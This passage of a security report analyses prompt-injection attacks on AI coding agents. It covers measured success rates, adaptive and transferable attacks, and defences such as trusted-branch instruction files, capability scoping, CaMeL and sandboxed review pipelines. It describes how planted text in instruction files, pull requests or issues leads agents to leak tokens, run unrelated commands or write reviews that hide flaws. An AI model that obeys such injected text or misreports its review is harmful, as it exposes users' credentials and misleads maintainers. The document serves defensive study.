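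| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 0% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 10% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 20% |
| Cline, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 90% |
| Cline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |

Since the model is the same in each row, changes to the harness probably explain most of the fall for Claude Code and Cursor. The researchers point out that both now show the model only the names of tools at first, so the misleading description doesn't reach it. Anthropic documents this behaviour, so the protection does not depend on secrecy. But the researchers developed the attack against older releases, and an attack designed for the new ones might do better.

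### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, usually written before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or revises each attack to get past that defence.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

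One of the 12 was spotlighting, the defence that Microsoft had applied to only some of the text from Azure DevOps. Another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search raised the rate above 95% for both. A competition with more than 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on the other defence.

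These results are a strong reason to distrust low scores from static tests, but they don't isolate the effect of exposure. Besides knowing how the defences worked, the adaptive attackers saw the result of each attempt and had far more computing power. The search program proposed variations, scored them and kept improving the best ones, which can be done using only the model's replies.

Nasr and colleagues also found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked against the prompting-based defences and those that worked with no defence. This suggests that attackers did not need detailed knowledge of those defences. Feedback and persistence probably mattered more, and an attacker can get feedback by installing the product and testing attacks privately.

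*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., November 2026) suggests the same. In the study, teams of AI agents searched for planted text that would hijack another model. The agents saw each attempt's score and the target's response, and they shared notes and their best results.

The target had to make a tool call that was unrelated to the user's request but usually harmless, because the researchers wanted to measure whether a model would follow a stranger's instruction, not whether it could recognise a dangerous one. They report that static attacks stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks by human testers have now nearly stopped working on recent Gemini models. Their strongest automated attackers still succeeded, even against models that had done well in public tests, and all the targets became less resistant as the attackers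 became more capable.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that an attacker's capability may be a significant factor in whether an attack succeeds. Their results show that a capable attacker with feedback can improve an attack without reading a harness's source code. They used 100 synthetic scenarios and turned off the protections that Google places outside its Gemini models, so the results do not describe finished products.

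### Attacks that work on several products

If an attack depended mainly on the details of one product, it would rarely work on another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well attacks transfer between models. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

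The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The attacks that beat the strongest model therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share. An attacker could develop such an attack on one model and use it on another without studying the second. However, the organisers kept each scenario's conversation the same and changed only the model, so they did not test whether attacks transfer between harnesses.

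Participants also saw the conversation before the attack, the exact action they had to cause and the tools the agent had used, though not the full tool definitions. The organisers note that a real attacker would need separate reconnaissance to learn this. Exposed internals could reveal some of it, such as tool names, but not the contents of a private conversation.

There is one example of transfer between harnesses. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an attack that used the same exploit against Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review. The researchers spread instructions through a library's source code and did not need hooks, skills, plugins, MCP servers or configuration files, so the attack evidently did not depend on a loading rule found in only one product.

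Gemini CLI's source code has always been open, while Claude Code's was closed until the leak. Li and colleagues had the source code of both harnesses when they tested them, and a larger share of escalation paths worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Gemini CLI. In these tests, the closed product was not safer once researchers could read its code, though the two harnesses ran different models. Because the researchers had access to both codebases, the results don't measure how much secrecy had protected Claude Code before the leak.

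Nor had secrecy kept Check Point's researchers from finding serious flaws in Claude Code before the leak.

### Two results for auto mode

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned found a 0.00% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), which describes independent testing, reported a rate of 60% to 80% on a small sample.

Both results can be correct. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that the contractor, Trajectory Labs, used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The contractor ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the independent tester's results as three, three and four successes, each out of five runs.

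The 95% Wilson score intervals for these success rates are 23% to 88% for three successes in five runs, 38% to 96% for four in five, and 0% to 0.5% for none in 720 attempts. The last range is correct only if the attempts are independent, but the ten runs of each scenario may tend to give the same result. If each scenario counts only once, the upper end is 5.1%.

The commissioned test measured how often a varied set of attacks worked, while the independent tester looked for one attack that worked and reported its success rate. A high rate for one selected attack is weak evidence of how well the average attack works, and a determined attacker may still succeed even if every attack in the varied set failed. Neither test compared attackers who knew the internals with attackers who didn't, so the difference between the results is not evidence about whether the leak helped attackers.

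### How many attempts would an attacker need?

A low success rate protects less when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 90% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs

n ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 460 |
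| 1% | 230 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 71% | 2 |

The last two rows use the averages from *QueryIPI*. For an attacker who can open pull requests freely, a higher success rate mainly saves attempts, so saying that attacks succeed more often is much the same as saying that they take less effort. The two claims differ for an attacker who gets only one chance before a maintainer notices, because that attacker cannot make up for a low success rate by trying again.

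The formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, but repeated runs of one payload often don't behave this way. In GitInject's GitHub tests, each attack worked in either all five runs or none. In the 2026 competition, successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. Only about one attempt in a hundred or fewer had originally succeeded against the Claude models. Success evidently depends much more on the attacker's text than on luck in a particular run.

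Suppose that one payload in 50 works half the time and the other 49 never work. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one payload at random and keeps repeating it has at most a 2% chance of ever succeeding. To do better, the attacker has to try different payloads. More generally, if payloads differ in how well they work, repeating a randomly chosen one gives a lower chance of success than the formula predicts from the average.

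Some scenarios in the competition were also probably much harder to attack than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of roughly 324 each. If participants had divided their attempts evenly and every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, attacks should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Participants could choose their scenarios, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

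The same problem affects predictions from short tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for a test by the security company Gray Swan. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 1,710 attempts for a 90% chance of success against Opus 5. But if attacks work only in a few scenarios, even 1,710 attempts might fail in any of the others.

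An attacker who revises the text after each failure can do better than the formula predicts. *IterInject* (2026) tested a program that used feedback to improve its attacks on four models, with 248 test cases per model. It succeeded in 635 of the 992 cases, including 616 where the starting text alone had failed. On average, the first success came on the third try, although the study's counts for one model are slightly inconsistent. The attacker can revise the text privately, on their own copy of the agent, and show the target only the finished version.

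### What defenders gain

Defenders can learn from exposed internals too. Anthropic already had its source code, so the gain goes mainly to customers and independent researchers. Adversa reported the deny-rule flaw within days of the leak. Li and colleagues used source code to map what 12 harnesses load, and they say new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline mitigate the threats they reported. One fix can protect every user who installs it, while an attacker has to exploit a flaw against each target.

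Even extracted prompts can help customers compare products. Liu, Xie and colleagues found that the system prompts of Trae and Cline explicitly restricted running commands, while Cursor's did not. They say this explains why attacks worked less often on Trae and Cline. The GPT-5 results fit this explanation best, with the split attack succeeding 20% of the time on those two products and 90% on Cursor. With the other models, success rates differed little between products.

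Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to test their products. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most researchers who build adaptive attackers withhold their code or models because criminals might misuse them, so others can't repeat the tests when a new model appears. The only openly available attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce rarely succeeded even against older models, so a vendor that tested with it might wrongly conclude that its product was safe.

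Customers benefit only if they act on what they learn. Zhou recommends checking the CLAUDE.md files in unfamiliar projects, avoiding broad permission rules and keeping sensitive sessions short. Another suggestion is to stay on a fixed version of Claude Code. This protects against a malicious new release, but it leaves known flaws that attackers can read about in place until the customer updates.

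### An experiment that would settle the question

Comparing attacks before and after March 2026 would not isolate the leak's effect, because models, harnesses and default settings also changed over that period. A controlled experiment would have to hold these constant and vary only what the attackers know.

Researchers could randomly assign teams of similar skill to three groups. The first would get the product and its public documentation. The second would also get the system prompts and the minified program, which is what outsiders had before the leak. The third would get the readable source code as well. The difference in attack success between the second and third groups would measure the leak's effect, and the difference between the first and second would measure the value of the information that was already available.

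Claude Code would be a poor test subject, since any team, or any AI model that helps it, may already know the leaked code. The researchers would need a new or heavily modified harness that no outsider had seen. Every team would have the same model, the same places to plant text, and the same limits on time and computing. The attacks would try to make the agent take harmless actions in projects the researchers own.

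Within each group, half the teams should see the result of every attempt and half should not. This would separate the effect of knowing the design from the effect of feedback, which *The Attacker Moves Second* does not do. Another group could receive the source code of an older version, to show how quickly leaked knowledge becomes less useful.

Each claim about the leak needs its own measure. For new attacks, the researchers would count the flaws that only the teams with source code found. For effort and expense, they would record the time, attempts and money each team used before its first success. For success rates, each team would submit one finished attack, and the researchers would run it on projects the team had never seen. They should treat each team as one unit, since attempts by the same team are not independent.

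Smaller effects need larger experiments to detect. Detecting a rise in attack success from 20% to 71%, as in *QueryIPI*, would take about a dozen independent results per group, while detecting a rise from 1% to 5% would take about 280. These sample sizes come from the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and 80% power.

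## Which defences hold when the attacker knows the design?

How well a defence holds once an attacker has read the source depends on whether it relies on secrecy, on a model's judgement, or on limits that software enforces outside the model.

Once an attacker has read them, unpublished tag names and undocumented loading rules offer no protection until the vendor changes them. Only values that the harness newly generates for each session stay unknown to the attacker.

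A model trained to distrust instructions in tool results still works after its design is published, and so does a classifier that screens text for injections. But the attacker can revise an injection in private until a version gets through.

An outside limit might be a token that cannot write to the project, or a file that the harness never loads. An attacker who reads the source learns about the limit but is still bound by it. The attacker can still look for a bug in the code that enforces the limit, as with Claude Code's 50-part limit, or for a harmful action that the limit permits. A vendor can fix the bug, but that fix does not prevent the permitted action.

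### GitInject's countermeasures

Isbarov and colleagues measured which attacks several workflow settings stop and how the settings affect ordinary reviews. They used the nine GitInject attacks that arrive through a pull request and five review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or noticing outdated documentation. They ran every scenario five times under each defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Review tasks completed | Attacks that remained |
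|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All |
| Do not store the GITHUB_TOKEN in the Git settings | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini API key, larger bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four manipulated reviews, larger bill |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Two attacks in the pull-request body, larger bill |
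| Those three measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Manipulated review through the pull-request body, larger bill |
| Author filter alone | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None of the nine |
| The three measures and the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None of the nine |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All, though the agent cannot merge |

Not storing the token had no drawbacks, and the researchers recommend it to every project that uses GitHub's fetching step, with or without an agent. This did not protect the Gemini key, which is kept elsewhere. Restricting the agent's tools blocked the command that read the key, but also stopped a review task that needed the shell.

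The author filter starts the agent only for contributors on a trusted list. It blocked all nine attacks in the test, but only because they all came from people outside the list. It also denies automatic review to the outside contributors the project wanted to serve, and it does not protect against a malicious instruction file that someone has already merged.

These figures come from fixed attacks that the researchers did not revise to get past each defence. An attacker who knew that a project removed Markdown files could look for another route for the attack. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML configuration files, and the Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues name these as possible routes but did not test them.

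A stronger model might have stopped one of the two attacks that survived the three measures, leaving only the one that increases the bill. In the main GitInject tests, manipulation through the pull-request body worked only with GPT-4o mini and two Gemini Flash models, though five failed runs are weak evidence of resistance.

### Why manipulated judgement survives

Four of the nine attacks made the agent leave a flaw out of its review. Limiting the agent's credentials and tools doesn't affect these attacks, because they only require it to read the code and post a comment, which is its job.

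Starting the agent only when source code changes doesn't help either, because the attacker can change a source file in the same pull request.

A project therefore has to either keep the attacker's instructions from reaching the agent or avoid making decisions based on the agent's review alone. Removing instruction files kept the instruction from the agent in three of the four manipulated reviews. In the fourth, the instruction was in the pull request's description. A project could withhold descriptions too, but the submitted code can contain misleading comments, and the agent needs the code to review it.

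### Instruction files from the trusted branch

Removing every Markdown file also removes the project's genuine guidance and any documentation the agent should review. A more precise remedy is to load instruction files only from the main branch:

1. The workflow fetches the main branch, and the harness takes its guidance from there.
2. The workflow supplies the proposed changes separately, as material to review.
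3. If the pull request changes an instruction file, the agent sees the change as part of the diff, with no more authority than the rest of the submitted text.
4. The new version takes effect only after a maintainer merges it.

An attacker who knows this rule gains little, because a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious file. The drawback is that nobody can test new instructions in the pull request that adds them.

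It is harder to say which files the rule must cover, because the vendor decides what its harness loads, and Isbarov and colleagues saw the list grow during their study. A workflow that names each file will miss any that the next version adds. The harness is a better place for the rule, because the vendor can update the rule and the list together. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, since the researchers tested removing the files, not loading trusted versions. But removal stopped all six attacks that used instruction files, and loading files from the trusted branch removes the same text.

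### Text that keeps its role and scope

Text can also gain authority during a session, when an agent copies it into an instruction file or a summary. To prevent this, the harness could record where each passage came from and keep that record with every copy. In the notation of Li and colleagues, if text from source j reaches source k, the harness would require

ρₖ ≤ ρⱼ and σₖ ≤ σⱼ

unless the user agreed to an exception. The copy could then have no higher role and no wider scope than the original.

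Software can't recognise every paraphrase, so a cautiously designed harness would apply the rule to whole sessions. Once an agent had read outside text, the user would have to approve anything it wrote to a file that later sessions load. The attacker would gain nothing by rewording the text, but the agent could no longer save useful notes on its own.

### An agent that reads and a job that writes

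An agent that reads text from strangers should not also have tools that can do damage. In a pipeline, one job can run the agent without access to secrets and pass on its findings in a fixed format. A second job, which runs an ordinary script rather than a model, checks the format and posts the result.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that separating the two roles improved protection by a factor of 323, and that requiring structured output from the reader reduced successful attacks to zero. Injected text still got into 63.7% of the reader's summaries. The separation limited what that text could trigger but didn't remove it, so it could still affect another agent that reads the summary later.

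Fixing a bug is harder to divide between agents, because the agent that edits the code has to know what is wrong. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the issue descriptions of 232 real bugs. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out the attacker's instruction in 97.0% of cases. When the agent that read the issue could not communicate with the one that edited the code, every attack failed, but the agents fixed none of the bugs.

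Twin Agent lets the reader send short hints to the editor, and a detector screens each hint. In this test, hints were limited to 100 characters. Twin Agent repaired 62.5% of the bugs, and no fixed attack succeeded.

The researchers then used their knowledge of the design to optimise short malicious hints and plant text that made the reader forward them. In separate tests the reader always complied, but the editor carried out the harmful action in only 11 of 232 full runs, or 4.7%. Repeating those 11 cases five times each produced no further successes, so chance played a part. The defence roughly doubled the cost of each task.

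This is good evidence about attacks through issues, but the editor could also read the whole project and the output of its commands, so an instruction planted in a test file would have reached it directly. A project that reviews strangers' code would have to treat that code as hostile too.

Permissions can also differ between agents in one session. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested this in *Authority Is Not a String* with CapScope, a permission system for a team of agents. An orchestrator plans the repair, a runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier retests it. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call uses the user's request and the project's file names to predict which permissions the task will need. The harness then fixes those permissions as the upper limit.

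Each agent holds a set of capabilities, written Cap[e, φ]. Here e is a type of action (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of its details, such as whether a file lies in a certain folder. The harness runs a tool call with details a only if the agent has a capability of the right type for which φ(a) is true. An agent can receive a narrower capability, with test φ′, only if

φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every a

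so delegation can never add permissions. Suppose the test output contains an instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. The runner reads it and may try to obey, but it has no permission to write.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One general list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
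| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The general list hardly helped, because the injected actions were ordinary operations in a software project. Under CapScope, the model still tried to perform the injected action in 34 runs, but the harness usually blocked it. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Loading that file from a trusted branch would complement CapScope when an outsider supplies the file.

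Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope with one small model, Qwen3.5 Flash, on five small Python repairs, and they did not adapt the attacks to CapScope. An attacker who had read the design might put instructions in a file name, which the first model call reads. They did not test this case. The attacker could also ask the patcher for a harmful edit to a file it is allowed to change.

Pipeline tokens need the same care. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential alone does not show which actions are authorised.

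### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. It develops Willison's earlier idea of pairing a privileged model with a quarantined one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program to carry out the request. The quarantined model has no tools and handles untrusted text, for example by summarising a document. Its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a security policy before making it.

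Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step. Knowing CaMeL's source code does not change this, because the program exists before either model reads the attacker's text. The text might still change a value within a permitted step, such as the address an email is sent to, and the security policies are meant to block such changes.

The guarantee can fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction in the applicant database reached the first two agents as data. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

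This is context privilege escalation between agents. To prevent it, the researchers send instructions and data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The gap exists, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it.

Sources disagree on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Hu and colleagues found that an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 30.9% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it. They allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual, but they put the original result at only about 35%. The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version of CaMeL reduced task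 performance less with stronger models.

An agent fixing a bug often can't plan everything in advance, because it doesn't know which file to edit until it has read the error. It can more easily plan a review, in which it fetches the diff, assesses it and posts a comment. But the quarantined model would write the assessment after reading the attacker's text. CaMeL could keep the reviewer from leaking a token, but the attacker's text could still distort the review.

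### Isolated execution and network limits

Bouras and colleagues say CapScope still needs a sandbox, because running a project's tests also runs the project's code, which the attacker may have written.

A pipeline should run contributed code on a disposable runner with no credentials, no access to the harness's process and no cache that a release job will use. An attacker who knows this arrangement can still run code there, but will find little worth stealing. The drawback is that tests that need private services or secret keys can't run there.

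The runner should also block every network address the job doesn't need. That alone would not stop an agent from publishing a token in a GitHub comment, as in GitInject, so network limits work better when a separate job does the posting.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a simpler test for deciding what an agent may do. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

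- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule is broader than Willison's three conditions because it covers the changes an agent makes as well as its communication.

The agent loses some function whichever property the designer removes. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems, so it may read only material from approved authors. It could not investigate a stranger's bug report. A web research agent can read anything and send requests anywhere, but must work without private data. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's details, so it needs the user's approval before each booking.

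None of this depends on secrecy, but the rule addresses only the most serious outcomes. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome. That makes sense for many assistants but not for a code reviewer, because a false response is what the attacker wants from it. An agent with no secrets could satisfy the rule and still describe a backdoor as safe.

### Model training and detectors

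Recent models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, at least in vendors' tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of models on a Gray Swan benchmark. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
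| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol use a different measure, the share of attack attempts that succeed. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, this was about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance that a real system will be breached.

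Results also depend heavily on the model's environment. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on the newer Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but this doesn't show how the model would respond to a planted CLAUDE.md.

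GitInject does not answer that question for current models either. The newest models it tested were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so it has no comparable results for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The gap matters because several models in GitInject refused instructions in a pull request's body but obeyed the same instructions in a file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same applies to injection tests.

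Detectors have to make a similar judgement. In the adaptive attack on Twin Agent, malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of 232 tasks. GitInject's planted review rule would be even harder to classify because it resembled a genuine one. A stricter detector would also reject real guidance. Detectors are still useful as an extra layer of defence. Hu and colleagues got their best balance of security and function by combining one with a written warning to the editor.

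### Human approval

Isbarov and colleagues point out that a maintainer can stop every attack they studied by refusing to start an outsider's workflow. But approving the workflow doesn't restrain the agent once it runs, so the maintainer has to inspect the contribution first, which removes much of the benefit of automatic review.

Approving individual actions is more precise but more tiring. In 27 of the 34 CapScope runs where the model tried the injected action, it tried more than once. Human approval was turned off in these runs, and Bouras and colleagues suggest that a user could end the attempts by rejecting the first one. A busy user might also approve the action after several prompts. Bouras and colleagues did not measure how users would respond, but Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as a way its own rule can fail.

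The agent's own summary can mislead, so the approval screen should show facts collected by ordinary software, such as the complete diff, the exact destination of a message and the permissions a job will receive. An attacker who knows what the screen shows can still try to make a harmful change look routine. Maintainers are more likely to read these details if they have to approve only a few important actions, such as merging code, publishing a release or changing an instruction file.

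### A public project that reviews outside contributions

Suppose a public project on GitHub wants an agent to review every stranger's pull request without waiting for a maintainer. It can't use an author filter or approve each run first. The agent will read hostile text, so the project has to limit what that text can reach:

1. **Trigger and files.** The review needs a model API key, so it runs under `pull_request_target`. The job fetches only the main branch, takes its instruction files from there and does not store the GITHUB_TOKEN. It receives the contribution as a text diff and never builds or runs it.
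2. **Agent.** The agent can read the diff and the main branch, but has no shell and cannot write files. A separate process holds the API key and forwards requests to the model provider, the only outside address the agent's job can reach.
3. **Posting.** The agent returns a list of findings in a fixed format. Another job, without a model, removes links and images and posts the list. Its token cannot change code.
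4. **Tests.** Contributed code runs in a separate `pull_request` job on a disposable runner, without secrets or a cache that release jobs use.
5. **Cost.** The workflow rejects very long submissions and limits both the number of reviews and the total spending.
6. **Merging.** The agent's review does not count as approval. A maintainer reads the complete diff before merging.

The agent can no longer push a correction, look up a library's documentation online or run code to confirm a suspicion. Some large but legitimate contributions will also need manual review.

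GitInject did not test this exact combination. In its closest test, which combined the three measures, an attacker could still manipulate the review and increase the bill. The cost limits would cap the bill, but an attacker could use up the allowance and leave other contributors without a review. The credential thefts in GitInject should fail because the agent has neither the credentials nor the tools to look for them. A bug in the harness or the posting script could still give an attacker another route.

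A comment in the submitted code, or the wording of the code itself, could still persuade the agent to overlook a flaw. The posted review could also carry the attacker's text to another agent that a maintainer uses later, so that agent should treat the review as untrusted. The most serious remaining risk is that the agent reports no problems, so the maintainer reads the diff less carefully.
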